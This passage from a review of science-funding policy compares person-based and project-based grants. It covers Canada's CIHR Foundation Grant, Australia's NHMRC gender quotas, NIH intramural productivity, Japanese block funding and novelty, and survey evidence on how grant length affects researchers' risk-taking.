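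The comparison on age is less fair to the Foundation Grant than it looks. From late 2016, CIHR made sure that early-career investigators received Project Grants in proportion to their applications, so the project scheme's good record on age was partly due to a rule. CIHR had excluded early-career investigators from the Foundation scheme, so it was odd to then treat the age of the winners as a reason to close the program.

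The scheme also failed to save time. Some scientists applied to both programs at once, and after CIHR cancelled a competition, it received far more applications than it had planned for. CIHR had also introduced remote reviewing, which many researchers disliked, and by 2019 it had committed to returning to face-to-face panels. These problems came from how CIHR ran the program, so they are little evidence for or against funding people.

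A committee chaired by Terry Snutch of the University of British Columbia had recommended keeping the Foundation Grant with major changes. It proposed a single face-to-face review and a quarter of the budget for investigators' own research. CIHR's leaders decided that adjustments wouldn't be enough. In June 2019, a group of scientists wrote a letter objecting and suggesting a new scheme of the same type. Strong replied in a second *Message from the President* (2019) that several of the listed signatories hadn't known their names were on the letter.

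### Nobody measured the research

CIHR closed the Foundation Grant without knowing whether it had produced better science. Its evaluators judged that it was too early to assess the results beyond counts of papers and citations. Winners had stronger citation records than losers, but CIHR commissioned that analysis for the 2017 expert panel, when the oldest grants were less than two years old. The figures therefore mostly confirm that reviewers picked people with good records, as CIHR had told them to.

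CIHR's staff had designed an annual survey asking grant holders about their research, their publications and what was holding them back. They were about to launch it when CIHR moved the resources for monitoring to running the competitions. The agency's usual reports wouldn't have helped in time, because scientists file them only after a grant ends. Under the old program, only 29 percent of grants had a report.

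The evaluators found that both the length and the size of a grant in the old program predicted how many papers it produced, and that length was the better predictor. This doesn't prove that longer grants cause more papers, since panels may give more time to stronger applicants. But the evaluators wrote that their evidence supported longer-term or renewable funding for health researchers, which was one of the aims of the scheme CIHR had just closed.

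### Judging the scientist or the science

CIHR's split created a natural experiment, because the same agency was now judging applications in two ways. In *Are gender gaps due to evaluations of the applicant or the science?* (*The Lancet*, 2019), Witteman, Hendricks and colleagues used it to study why men win more research money than women. They analyzed 23,918 applications from 7,093 scientists between 2011 and 2016, covering the old programs and both new ones. About 37 percent of the scientists were women, and 15.8 percent of all applications succeeded.

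They reasoned that if women did worse because reviewers thought less of their research, the gap should be largest where reviewers focused on the research. If women did worse because reviewers thought less of them as scientists, the gap should be largest in the Foundation competition. The statistical model adjusted for age and field, because women are more common among younger scientists and outside biomedical research. It also accounted for the many people who applied more than once.

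| Program | What reviewers mainly judged | Women's chance of success compared with men's | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional programs | The research | 0.9 points lower | 2.0 lower to 0.2 higher |
| Project Grant | The research | 0.9 points lower | 3.2 lower to 1.4 higher |
| Foundation Grant | The scientist | 4.0 points lower | 6.7 lower to 1.3 lower |

A four-point gap is large when only about 12 percent of applications succeed, as in the first two Foundation competitions. The study's odds ratio of 0.705 for the Foundation Grant compares the gap between women and men there with the gap in the traditional programs, where a woman's odds of success were 0.934 times a man's. Multiplying the two ratios puts a woman's odds in the Foundation competition at about two-thirds of a man's.

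The study's preprint, *Female grant applicants are equally successful when peer reviewers assess the science* (2018), traced the gap to the first stage, where reviewers concentrated on the applicant. CIHR's later data fit this, because women who reached the second stage kept their share of the awards. Research in other countries is also consistent with this. *Gender inequities in medical research funding is driving an exodus of women* reports that men applying for early-career grants in the Netherlands scored higher than women as researchers but not on their proposals. In Sweden, reviewers of fellowship applications scored the most productive women about the same as the least productive men.

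The Canadian study is good evidence that asking reviewers to judge the person disadvantaged women. It is weaker evidence that the reviewers were biased, because Witteman and colleagues had no data on publications. Men in CIHR's programs published about 0.7 more papers a year than women, so reviewers may simply have rewarded productivity, as they were told to. The Swedish result, which took productivity into account, makes it less likely that productivity explains the whole gap.

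Scientists also chose which program to enter, and those confident enough to apply on their record may differ from those who preferred to submit a project. CIHR's rules limited this choice, since established grant holders could apply for a Foundation Grant only if an existing grant was due to end between certain dates. The programs differed in more than the weights, and the Foundation competitions were smaller. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, the 3.1-point difference between the two new programs falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, while the comparison with the traditional programs is firmer.

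The study also can't show which scheme funded better research. Witteman and colleagues conclude that the quality of women's proposals doesn't explain the gap, but they measured only whether applications won funding, not what the winners went on to discover. Two of the four researchers had helped found an association that criticized the Foundation Grant, although one of them also held a Foundation Grant. CIHR staff ran the analysis because the data were confidential.

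### Concentration as an objection to funding people

Canada's experience supports an old complaint about person-based funding, that it directs money to scientists who have already had the most. Under CIHR's old program, men's grants averaged about $527,000 over 4.1 years and produced an average of 11.4 papers, while women's averaged $453,000 over 3.7 years and produced 8.5. Because a publication record depends partly on earlier grants, a panel that judges the next application on publications will reward the scientist who got the longer and larger grant last time. A small early advantage, from luck or a famous university, can grow with each round.

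Project grants have this problem too, since preliminary data also cost money, but a newcomer with a good plan can at least compete on the plan. In Australia, the complaint predates the current scheme. A researcher quoted in *The impact of caring for children on women's research output* said, "The old boys' club is growing as track record becomes more important." According to *Meta-research*, a survey-based study of Australian applicants, scientists whose records have gaps because of illness or caring for children can fail for reasons unrelated to their ability.

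Defenders of person-based funding can reply that the problem is how panels judge people, and that funders can correct it with rules. The committee that wanted to keep the Foundation Grant took roughly this view and asked CIHR to track results by field, gender and minority status so that CIHR could deal with any bias. CIHR had already tried one such rule, inviting more women to the second stage if too few passed the first. After that, women made up 28.1 percent of applicants and 28.4 percent of grant holders.

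The rule ensured that women won their share, but it didn't change reviewers' judgments. CIHR didn't need to use it in the 2016–17 competition but did in both later ones, even though it had introduced training for reviewers on unconscious bias. It said it wasn't willing to keep correcting the first stage indefinitely. CIHR could have set similar rules for small universities and clinical research, but correcting for gender, institution, field and age would have left the panel making few of the decisions itself.

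### Australia's Investigator Grants

The National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), Australia's largest public funder of health research, announced the first Investigator Grants in August 2019. Each provides flexible research money and, if the scientist needs one, a salary for five years. NHMRC's *Investigator Grant applications recommended for funding commencing 2026* lists the aims as freedom to pursue new directions, creative research, opportunities for scientists at all career stages and less time spent on applications. The scheme takes up about 40 percent of the agency's competitive funding, according to Times Higher Education's *Gender quotas for research grants 'risk unintended consequences'* (2022).

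Reviewers for Australia's NHMRC put even more weight on applicants' track records than CIHR did overall, because there is no second stage based on a full proposal. Under the NHMRC's *Investigator Grants 2026 Guidelines* (2025), track record counts for 70 percent of the score, with 35 points for publications, 20 for research impact and 15 for leadership. The other 30 percent is for the knowledge that the proposed research might produce.

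Australia protects younger scientists by separating applicants by career stage, whereas Canada had excluded early-career applicants. Australian applicants enter at one of two Emerging Leadership levels or three Leadership levels, so a recent PhD graduate doesn't compete with a professor. In the 2026 round, 104 of about 234 grants went to the Leadership levels and the rest, more than half, to the Emerging Leadership levels.

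The main problem was the gender gap in funding. Anne Kelso, then NHMRC's chief executive, reported in *Towards gender equity in Australian health and medical research funding* (2022) that in the first three rounds men won about 35 percent more grants than women and 67 percent more money. The average man's award was therefore about 24 percent larger than the average woman's. Women were the majority of applicants at the lowest level but only about 20 percent at the highest, where the grants were biggest.

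The cause was also different from Canada's. Most of the gap at the top arose before anyone applied, because so many women had already left research. Men also had a somewhat higher success rate in each of those rounds, as Kelso (2022) acknowledges in *CEO Communique*. A rule like Canada's would have done little to close the gap. Even if one in ten of each group succeeds, when 80 men and 20 women apply, eight men and two women get grants.

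### What changed after 2022

NHMRC had been using part of its Investigator Grant budget to fund women who scored just below the cutoff, and in 2022 it raised that share from 8 to 20 percent. This closed the gender gap at the Emerging Leadership levels, the lowest of which needed no correction, but not at the Leadership levels.

For the 2023 round, NHMRC set up separate Leadership competitions, one for men and one for women and non-binary scientists, and aimed to award equal numbers of grants in each. It also gave every Leadership winner the same research package of A$400,000 a year, instead of giving more to applicants with higher scores, as it had before. NHMRC (2022) said that equal funding for the two groups had been the most popular option in its consultation, but that equal numbers of grants would produce very similar outcomes. It expected little loss of quality. Its modeling, based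 on past rounds, suggested that the extra applicants funded would all score above 5 on a 7-point scale, where 5 means excellent.

| | First three rounds, 2019–2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants by gender | About 35% more to men, all levels | 51 to women, 49 to men, Leadership levels | 53 and 51 to the two groups, Leadership levels |
| Women among applicants at the top level | About 20% | 30% | Not reported |

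The 2023 figures come from NHMRC's *Gender Equity 2023 Report Card*, and the 2026 figures from its *2026 Investigator Grants Outcomes Snapshot*. In 2023, women received more money than men for the first time, and more women than men applied at the first Leadership level. The rise in women applying at senior levels is the more encouraging sign, because NHMRC's policy already guaranteed equal numbers of grants. If the rise continues, the quota may become unnecessary, and NHMRC has promised to end it when it achieves its goals or proves ineffective. But the rise could also reflect women applying sooner because their chances had improved, rather than fewer women leaving research.

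A funder can keep judging people and still divide the money evenly between men and women. This is somewhat less fair to individuals, because the smaller group of applicants gets better odds. If women are a third of applicants and win half the grants, they are twice as likely to succeed as men. Before adopting the rule, NHMRC warned that quotas might push senior men into its other schemes and widen the gender gaps there.

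The reply is less convincing for disadvantages unrelated to gender. NHMRC changed who competes with whom but left track record as the main criterion, so the new rules don't help a man who was ill for two years or anyone at a poorly funded university. For these scientists, Australia relies on reviewers to judge a record relative to the applicant's opportunities. *The impact of caring for children on women's research output* notes that it is unclear how reviewers do this or whether they do it consistently. *Meta-research* describes a disabled scientist who showed that NHMRC's reviewers hadn't properly compared the scientist's record with those of peers.

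The state totals in NHMRC's 2026 snapshot don't show the lopsided results that Canada had, but they are much coarser than totals by university. Applicants in New South Wales and Victoria submitted 70 percent of the 2026 applications and won 73 percent of the grants. Tasmania and the Northern Territory won one grant from 27 applications, too few to draw conclusions from. Monash University received $50.5 million of the $430 million awarded nationally, about 12 percent, according to *Monash awarded $50.5 million for medical research through NHMRC Investigator Grants*. These totals aren't enough to judge whether that is too much, because they don't show how many strong applicants Monash had.

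NHMRC's report card and snapshot cover who applied and who won, so they can't show whether flexible money led to the new directions and creative research the scheme was meant to encourage. The grants from the first round have now run their five years, and NHMRC could compare what those scientists published with the work of applicants who narrowly missed out. It can't make the same comparison for scientists who won under the equal-numbers rule until at least the end of 2028, when the first of their grants finish.

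## Standing laboratory budgets compared with competitive grants

Scientists in the Canadian and Australian schemes still had to win their money in a competition. Some laboratories instead receive block funding, which is steady money given to an institution or laboratory without a competition over projects. If security lets scientists take risks, its effects should be easiest to see in these laboratories, because nobody has to write a proposal or promise a particular result. Researchers have compared the two kinds of laboratory at NIH and in Japan.

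### How NIH reviews its own scientists

In 2022, NIH spent about $39 billion on research at universities and other outside institutions (its extramural program) and about $5 billion on its own laboratories (its intramural program). Intramural scientists are NIH employees who can't apply for R01s or NIH's other extramural grants, and they rarely have competitive funding from elsewhere. Each institute's scientific director sets their budgets, relying heavily on a board of outside experts.

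NIH appointed its first Board of Scientific Counselors in 1956, according to NIH's *Boards of Scientific Counselors (BSC)*. Under NIH's *Policies and Procedures to Guide Boards of Scientific Counselors* (2017), a board reviews every scientist with independent resources at least once every four years, mainly on what they have done since the last review. The board gives more weight to plans if the scientist is new or has had uneven results.

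The reviewers get a CV, up to three recent papers, a list of former trainees with their current jobs, and a report on each project, usually no longer than 12 pages. The scientist gives a talk, takes questions, and then meets the reviewers without the scientific director present. The board considers eight criteria, including productivity, mentoring and innovation. Under innovation, it asks whether the work includes high-risk projects. It then recommends whether the scientist's budget, space and staff should grow, shrink or stay the same.

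NIH's internal scientists do not apply for grants, but their work is still reviewed. Like HHMI's reviews, these look back at a few chosen papers. HHMI ends the appointment of an investigator who fails, while an NIH board can recommend a smaller laboratory. New internal scientists at NIH have less security, since they usually wait seven years for a tenure decision and go through two or three reviews in that time.

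### Papers, citations and clinical use per dollar

In *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants* (*eLife*, July 2026), Zheng, Yang and colleagues compared what NIH got for its money from its own scientists and from the outside researchers it funds. They studied 1,594 internal and 97,054 external grants from 2009 to 2019. (Some captions give 98,648 external grants, which is the total for both groups.) Internal scientists don't apply for grants, so the internal "grants" are the numbered projects under which NIH's database lists their work. An internal project cost about $420,000 a year at the start of the period and $450,000 at the end, always more than the average external grant.

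The grants led to 621,138 papers. Zheng and colleagues left out papers that acknowledged both kinds of funding, and measured the rest in five ways:

- the number of papers
- the Relative Citation Ratio, which adjusts citations for a paper's field and age
- a computer prediction of whether a clinical article will cite the paper
- the number of citations from clinical articles
- the number of papers with at least one such citation

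For each project and year, they calculated a cost per unit of output:

$$R = \frac{C}{O} \times \frac{P}{T}$$

Here $C$ is the money spent so far, $O$ is the output so far, $P$ is the number of papers published so far and $T$ is the project's total number of papers up to 2020. The second fraction allows for papers that appear late. If a project has spent $2 million and published five of its eventual ten papers, the plain cost is $400,000 per paper and the adjusted cost is $200,000. The ratio is undefined when output is zero, so it is badly suited to counting projects that failed completely.

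Before adjustment, external grants were cheaper per paper, per unit of the citation ratio and on the predicted clinical measure. The gap was smaller for actual clinical citations, and internal research was just as cheap for some project lengths.

Zheng and colleagues then ran regressions that adjusted for each project's topic and for the principal investigator's earlier papers, citations, projects, experience and collaborators. External grants still produced more papers and citations per dollar, but internal projects now produced more clinical citations per dollar. To check this, the team estimated how likely each project was to be internal, much as Azoulay and colleagues had estimated scientists' chances of an HHMI appointment. They found the same pattern whether they matched each internal project with the most similar external grant from the same starting year or with the four most similar.

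The adjustment for topic is coarse because the team sorted all the projects into five broad clusters. Internal projects are more often about viruses, cancer and genes, and less often about adolescents, the brain and maternal health. NIH runs its own Vaccine Research Center, for example, and vaccine work may attract clinical citations faster than other work in the same cluster.

### Why the two programs might produce different things

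Zheng and colleagues suggest that each program produces what its institution rewards. Universities promote people for papers and citations, while NIH can hire scientists whose interests already fit its mission of improving health. The study doesn't test this explanation directly. If the explanation is right, internal research is more useful to clinicians because of the scientists NIH selects, not because those scientists have secure budgets.

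The team tested the most obvious alternative explanation, that internal scientists do more research on people. Among long projects, internal ones instead leaned toward animals and cells, and external ones toward humans. Location may also matter, because some internal scientists work at NIH's own research hospital, and the clinical articles that cite them may come from colleagues there. The clinical counts, as the study describes them, don't separate citations by colleagues from those by other researchers.

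Universities also pay part of the cost of external research. Zheng and colleagues repeated their analysis with external overhead raised by 30 percent, based on an estimate that universities fail to recover about that share of their overhead costs. External grants kept a smaller but still significant lead in papers and citations, and the lead of internal research in clinical citations grew.

This was a mild adjustment. By Wahls's rule of thumb, a grant with $250,000 in direct costs carries about $125,000 in overhead, so raising the overhead by 30 percent adds $37,500, or a tenth of the total. A reviewer of the study by Zheng and colleagues had suggested treating the recorded overhead as 70 percent of the true figure, which would add about 14 percent to the total. Neither version includes what universities spend on setting up new laboratories and subsidizing graduate students, who do much of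 the work. Counting this spending might shrink the external lead further, although the five measures also leave out the benefit of training those students.

Professors have less time for research than internal scientists, who neither teach nor write grant applications. This may be why internal projects produced more papers each in the early years. But universities often pay part of the salaries of professors who do research for NIH, in return for teaching, so NIH's spending per paper understates the full cost of the professors' papers.

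The same reviewer suggested another explanation for the early lead: data on internal projects begin in 2008, so some laboratories that look new in 2009 may have been running for years. Zheng and colleagues removed the projects they could trace back to 2008, but accept that they may have missed some. The reviewer also worried that counting a paper in full for each external grant it acknowledges makes external grants look more productive. The team replied that the vast majority of papers acknowledge only one project.

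The study excludes older projects and grants with a renewal on record, so it mainly covers new projects, and new internal projects usually start when NIH hires someone. It therefore provides little evidence about an established internal scientist in the fifteenth year of a line of work, the kind of scientist most likely to benefit from a patient funder. Clinical citations also take about seven years to build up, and the data stop in 2020, so the internal advantage in these citations depends largely on projects from the first few years.

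None of the five measures captures novelty. A careful study of a known virus can draw many clinical citations, while a new idea may draw none for a decade. Zheng and colleagues note that critics call NIH's grant review conservative, so internal scientists, who are judged on past work, might be expected to do better on many measures. They did better only on clinical use. That is valuable to a health agency, but it doesn't show that secure scientists take more risks.

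### Japan's laboratory allowances

Wang, Lee and Walsh (2018), in *Funding model and creativity in science*, measured the novelty of papers by Japanese scientists. Japan's national universities follow an old German model in which a full professor heads a small unit, called a chair, with a couple of junior colleagues. Each chair gets a research allowance from the university regardless of its past results. After professors' salaries, the allowance was only about $15,000 to $35,000 a year, so it guaranteed much less money than HHMI does. Scientists who wanted more money applied for competitive project grants, mostly from the government's Grants-in-Aid program.

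Wang and colleagues used a survey that started from 9,558 papers published between 2001 and 2006, with extra weight on the most cited ones. The survey team found a Japanese author to contact for 7,652 of the papers, and 2,081 replied. Wang and colleagues analyzed the 1,399 replies from professors of all ranks. Each professor estimated what share of the project's money had come from each source. These estimates are better than a paper's acknowledgments, where scientists rarely mention their university's block funding and may list a grant that had little to do with the work.

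On average, 41 percent of a project's money came from the scientist's own institution and 33 percent from Grants-in-Aid. Wang and colleagues called a project competitively funded if at least a quarter of its money came from outside the institution, and three-quarters of the projects qualified. This definition is loose, because it counts a project with 70 percent block money as competitive, and also one with a large gift from a company. Stricter definitions gave similar results, except that the finding for women was no longer statistically significant.

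### Measuring novelty by unusual combinations

The novelty measure rests on the idea that new knowledge often comes from combining existing knowledge in unusual ways. Wang and colleagues looked at which journals a paper cites together. A chemistry paper that cites two chemistry journals is ordinary, while one that cites a chemistry journal and a linguistics journal is not. They counted every pair of journals cited together in a given year across the whole Web of Science, a large database of scientific papers. For journals $i$ and $j$, they calculated

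$$\text{commonness}_{ij} = \frac{N_{ij}}{\dfrac{N_i}{N} \times \dfrac{N_j}{N} \times N}$$

where $N_{ij}$ is the number of times the two appear as a pair, $N_i$ and $N_j$ are the numbers of pairs that include each journal, and $N$ is the number of all pairs. The bottom of the fraction is how often the two would appear together by chance.

Suppose there are a million pairs in a year, and one journal appears in 10,000 of them and another in 2,000. The two would appear together 20 times by chance. If they appear together 200 times, their commonness is 10, and if they appear together five times, it is 0.25.

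A paper with 20 references contains 190 pairs of references. Wang and colleagues ranked the pairs from rarest to most common and took the value at the 10th percentile, so that one stray reference couldn't determine the score. They then took the negative logarithm, so a higher score means a more novel paper.

The keyword measures in the HHMI study show whether a scientist has moved to newer or different topics, while journal pairs show whether a paper draws on sources that other scientists rarely combine. Ke, Pan and Mao (2025), in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, review other versions that use pairs of chemicals, keywords or concepts, some of which count only new combinations.

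All these measures have the advantage of not depending on how other scientists receive the work. Ke and colleagues report that novel papers tend to appear in less prestigious journals and gain recognition late, so a citation count taken after a few years would undervalue them. But a paper can score high because its author cites carelessly, and a surprising experiment with a conventional reference list will score low. Journals are also a crude proxy for ideas, especially general journals that cover many fields.

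### Who did more novel work with competitive money

Wang and colleagues found that competitively funded papers were more novel. They had expected the opposite, because reviewers prefer safe plans and scientists feel bound by what they have promised. After adjusting for field, year, number of authors, number of references and foreign collaborators, competitively funded papers scored 0.35 higher on novelty. Because the scores are logarithms, the journal pairs that determined them were about 30 percent less common. The difference is real but modest, about a sixth of the normal spread between papers.

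The average hides large differences between scientists. The table shows each group's score relative to the higher-status group on block funding, based on the study's regression estimates.

| Group | Mainly block funding | Competitive funding |
|---|---|---|
| Associate and full professors | 0 | 0.60 |
| Assistant professors | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Men | 0 | 0.40 |
| Women | 0.28 | −0.27 |
| Seven most prestigious universities | 0 | 0.89 |
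| Other universities | 0.33 | 0.58 |

Senior scientists did more novel work with competitive money, while assistant professors did more novel work with block money. Assistant professors on block funding did the most novel work of any rank and funding combination, but junior and senior scientists did not differ with all funding types combined. Women also appeared to do more novel work with block money, but they led only about 5 percent of the papers, so that estimate is uncertain. Scientists outside the top seven universities gained less from competitive money than those inside, but the difference could be due to chance.

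The study provides firm evidence that competitive funding was associated with a smaller gain in novelty for assistant professors than for their senior colleagues. The evidence is weaker that assistant professors' work was less novel under competitive funding than under block funding. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, the drop from 0.71 to 0.37 isn't clearly different from zero, and neither is the drop for women.

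### How status could change the effect of a grant

An applicant's status could matter before or after the grant is awarded. Before the award, a panel may accept an odd idea from a famous professor and reject the same idea from a newcomer without preliminary data. Newcomers who expect this will submit their safer ideas. Wang and colleagues have no data on rejected proposals, so they can't tell whether panels are biased or applicants are cautious. They regard the two as part of the same problem, since applicants who expect bias become cautious.

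A scientist with several sources of money can spend some of it on work they didn't propose, but one who depends on a single grant has to deliver what the proposal promised. Capecchi risked losing his funding when he diverted his NIH money to gene targeting, and an assistant professor under Japan's chair system had more to fear from diverting a grant.

Wang and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations using a survey question about whether the project had gone as planned. If it had, they reasoned, the grant couldn't have changed its course, so any difference must come from which ideas won funding. In projects that went to plan, assistant professors' competitively funded papers scored about 0.2 lower than their block-funded ones. In projects that changed course, the gap was about 1.3. Wang and colleagues read this as a sign that competitive grants both select safer ideas from junior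 scientists and make their later work more conventional.

The reasoning is weak, and Wang and colleagues themselves say it involves "perhaps heroic assumptions." A grant can keep a project on plan, either because it pays for every step or because the scientist is afraid to change course. Grouping projects by whether they changed course therefore partly groups them by the grant's effect. The pattern is also reversed at universities outside the top seven, where competitively funded papers scored about 0.1 higher than block-funded ones when projects went to plan and about 0.6 higher when projects changed course.

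The survey also started from published papers, so it left out projects that produced nothing. If risky projects failed more often on block funding, the survey would understate how much risky work block funding supported. Wang and colleagues accept that this might explain the higher average for competitive funding. They argue that it can't easily explain the reversal, because novel projects would have to fail more often on competitive funding for junior scientists but on block funding for senior ones.

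### Security without selection or a reward

Together, these studies count against the claim that secure funding alone produces novel work. NIH's internal scientists have secure funding and produce research that clinicians use, but nobody has shown that their work is unusually original. In Japan, noncompetitive funding was associated with papers that were less novel on average.

Manso's theory, which pairs tolerance for early failure with a reward for later success, suggests a reason. Japan's allowances arrived regardless of what the chair had achieved, so they were closer to the fixed wage in the lemonade-stand experiment, which led to less exploration than pay for late results. NIH's internal system is closer to what Manso recommends, because a scientist has about four years to try something and then gains or loses resources. Applying the journal-pair measure to NIH's internal papers would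 test his theory better than the Japanese study did.

HHMI's results are compatible with the Japanese ones, because HHMI investigators also won a competition, based on their records, and got far more money. The Japanese allowance provides security without careful selection or a large budget, and it may have been too small to pay for ambitious experiments. Controlling for project budgets didn't change the Japanese results, but few large-budget projects would have run on block money alone.

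Secure funding seems most likely to matter for people whom a panel would otherwise doubt. Evidence from Europe also suggests that junior scientists respond most to how funders treat them. Ke and colleagues describe a 2022 study of the European Research Council, a large competitive funder, which found that applicants with a history of risky research were less likely to win. Early-career winners took more risks afterward than unsuccessful applicants, but the grants had no such effect on advanced researchers. Winning a competition was therefore associated with riskier work by young scientists in Europe but, less certainly, with more conventional work in Japan.

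If this is right, many funders give stable support to the wrong people. HHMI requires seven years of independent work before a scientist can apply, and Canada shut early-career investigators out of its Foundation Grant. The established scientists who remain eligible already have the reputation to win money for unusual ideas. Japan has been shifting money from block funding to competitive projects since 2004, and Wang and colleagues warn that this may discourage the junior researchers who will later lead their fields.

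## Whether longer grants change what scientists do

HHMI investigators, Pioneer Award winners and Japanese professors on university allowances all work under several unusual conditions at once, so studies of them can't isolate the effect of funding length. Length is one of the easiest terms for a funder to change, and funders often say it matters. HHMI, for example, said its move to seven-year terms would let scientists take more risk.

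Existing grants don't provide a good test of the effect of length. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, examined 222,041 grants that US universities received between 2000 and 2012. Hardly any ran for more than six years, and a grant that lasted a year longer also tended to be worth about $500,000 more. The median grant was $300,000 over three years, so an experiment with enough grants to detect an effect would be very expensive. Myers and Tham instead asked professors about hypothetical grants. Their study still appears to be a working paper.

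### An imaginary grant of random size and length

Between October 2022 and March 2023, Myers and Tham invited 131,672 professors at about 150 of the largest US research universities by email to take a survey. Only 4,388 (3.33 percent) finished it. The analysis covers the 4,175 respondents who were professors and did some research. Their fields ranged from engineering to history, and 59 percent had tenure.

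Each professor imagined suddenly receiving a grant. A computer randomly picked one of five amounts between $100,000 and $2 million, and a length between two and ten years. They could spend the money on any research but couldn't extend the deadline. They then chose the two most important changes the grant would let them make from a list of five.

The table shows the share of respondents who chose each option. The last two columns, converted from Myers and Tham's estimates, show how many percentage points that share changed when the grant was twice as long or twice as large.

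| Change in research | Chose it | Twice as long | Twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase the size of ongoing projects | 61% | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Increase speed | 36% | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| Increase accuracy or reliability | 17% | +1.2 | −0.2 |

Only three of these effects are statistically significant after correcting for the table's ten tests. Longer grants and larger grants both made professors care less about speed, and larger grants also made them more likely to expand existing work. Everyone had to pick two options, so the figures show changes in priorities and would stay the same if a grant let a laboratory do more of everything.

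Myers and Tham take the result on speed as a sign that scientists race partly to win their next grant. The result on ongoing projects surprised them more, because earlier research had found that drug companies explore more after a cash windfall. One explanation they offer is that a new line of work needs people who are hard to find, such as a postdoctoral researcher with the right skills, so a large sum is easier to spend on a project that already has its staff. Professors with larger grants said they would spend a bigger share on their own salary and training and a smaller share on other people's wages. That fits the explanation, but Myers and Tham can't tell whether professors expected trouble hiring or just didn't want more staff.

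This survey result bears slightly on the HHMI study, where investigators had bigger budgets than the prize winners and changed topics more often. If money alone pushes scientists toward their existing work, the bigger budgets are less likely to be why HHMI investigators changed topics more. But the effect in the survey is tiny, and HHMI's budgets were far bigger than the survey's hypothetical ones.

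### Longer grants and tenure

On average, a longer grant had no detectable effect on willingness to take risks. Myers and Tham then used machine learning to search for groups of professors who responded differently, and found that tenure best predicted the response. They estimate that doubling the length of a grant raised the share of tenured professors choosing riskier projects by about 3 percentage points and lowered the share among professors without tenure by 3 to 4 percentage points.

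Myers and Tham say that longer grants encourage risk only among the tenured, but their description omits the fall among everyone else. Much of that fall seems to come from the fifth of respondents who weren't in line for tenure. A rough calculation from the published estimates puts the effect on assistant professors waiting for a tenure decision close to zero.

Their explanation is that professors without tenure have an earlier deadline to worry about. The average tenure decision was about two and a half years away, and professors off the tenure track had contracts of about the same length, so even with an eight-year grant, they could lose their jobs in about three years. This would explain why longer grants didn't make these professors bolder, but not why the grants seemed to make some of them more cautious.

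Even among tenured professors, the changes funders actually make have small effects. On these estimates, HHMI's move from five years to seven would raise the share of tenured professors choosing riskier projects by about 1.4 percentage points. Myers and Tham calculate that changing a grant's size or length by 15 to 30 percent generally moves any choice by 1 to 2 points. Making a typical grant 30 percent longer and 15 percent smaller, roughly the difference between a MIRA and an R01, moved no option by more than about a point for professors as a whole. For a typical grant, 59 percent of tenured professors chose riskier projects, compared with 47 percent of other professors. Tenure may not account for that whole gap, since tenured professors also differ in age and experience, but the gap is far larger than the effect of adding a year or two to a grant.

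### What an extra year is worth

In the second experiment, an imaginary donor offered each professor a choice of two grants. The first ran for two to five years, and the professor knew how much it was worth. The second ran for six to ten years, and the professor had to name the amount that would make it exactly as attractive as the first. Myers and Tham used the answers to estimate a simple formula for the value of a grant:

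$$v = \alpha A^{\gamma} D^{1-\gamma}$$

Here $A$ is the total amount of money, $D$ is the number of years, and $\alpha$ is how much the researcher values grants in general. The weight on money, $\gamma$, lies between 0 and 1. If it were 1, extra time would be worth nothing, and if it were 0.5, a 1 percent increase in time would be worth as much as a 1 percent increase in money. Setting the values of the two grants equal gives the amount the second must be worth:

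$$A_2 = A_1 \left(\frac{D_1}{D_2}\right)^{(1-\gamma)/\gamma}$$

Myers and Tham estimate that $\gamma$ is 0.77, so a 1 percent increase in money is worth more than three times as much as a 1 percent increase in time. The average professor with $500,000 to spend over four years would accept a cut to about $467,000 to get a fifth year, or to about $405,000 to get eight years in total. Over eight years, that is about $51,000 a year instead of $125,000.

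The first grant in the experiment averaged about $780,000 over three and a half years, and at that size one more year was worth about $57,000. When Myers and Tham left out the people most willing to give up money for time, the figure fell to between $34,000 and $54,000, so they summarize it as about $50,000.

Myers and Tham estimate that MIRA grants lasted about 30 percent longer but provided 10 to 20 percent less money. Their formula implies that the average professor would give up only about 8 percent for the extra time. Some scientists said they were happy with the trade, while others feared they would have to lay people off. The formula leaves out MIRA's main attraction, the freedom from fixed aims, so it can't show whether MIRA was a bad deal.

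Professors may also put a low value on extra grant time because they expect to win other grants. The average respondent already had about $430,000 guaranteed over the next five years and hoped to raise another $550,000. Someone in that position can keep a laboratory running after one grant ends. A scientist who depends on a single award, as many MIRA holders do, would probably give up more grant money for an extra year.

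### Whether length changes who applies

Myers and Tham conclude that the terms of a grant probably matter more for who applies than for what the winners do with it. In the language used for the HHMI study, they expect the selection effect to be larger than the treatment effect. Their evidence is that professors value time differently. When they divided the sample into five groups using five traits that should affect this preference, an extra year was worth about $71,000 to the group that valued time most and $44,000 to the group that valued it least.

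The people who cared most about grant length tended to be younger, less dependent on expensive research, less reliant on grants for their salary and less successful at raising money. They were also more averse to risk, so a funder that offered longer, smaller grants to encourage bold research could attract more cautious applicants. Manso had left open how to attract creative people without also attracting others, and these answers suggest that longer grants alone won't do that.

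The conclusion about selection is still an inference, because nobody in the survey decided whether to apply for a grant. The difference between the two extreme groups is $27,000 on a grant of about $780,000, or less than 4 percent. Where only one or two applicants in ten succeed, many scientists would probably apply for both kinds of grant. Myers and Tham make a similar assumption in a separate calculation of what funders prefer, in which researchers pursue every type of grant on offer.

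Evidence from real programs offers some support for the broader idea that a scheme's terms affect who applies. *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022) reviews earlier research on French programs for new areas of research and a Swiss program for collaborative, breakthrough work. In both countries, scientists with a record of novel research were more likely to apply. They were no more likely than other applicants to win in France, and less likely in Switzerland. But these programs announced that they wanted unusual research, which is a much stronger signal than an extra year of funding.

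### What the imaginary grants leave out

The answers are hypothetical, and professors had nothing to lose by saying they would take risks, which probably inflates the 53 percent who chose riskier projects. This matters less for the effect of grant length, because professors who wanted to sound bold could do so whichever grant the computer had picked. A bigger worry is that each professor saw only one grant in the first experiment. With nothing to compare it with, professors offered four years and those offered six may have given similar answers, which would make the effect of length look smaller than it is.

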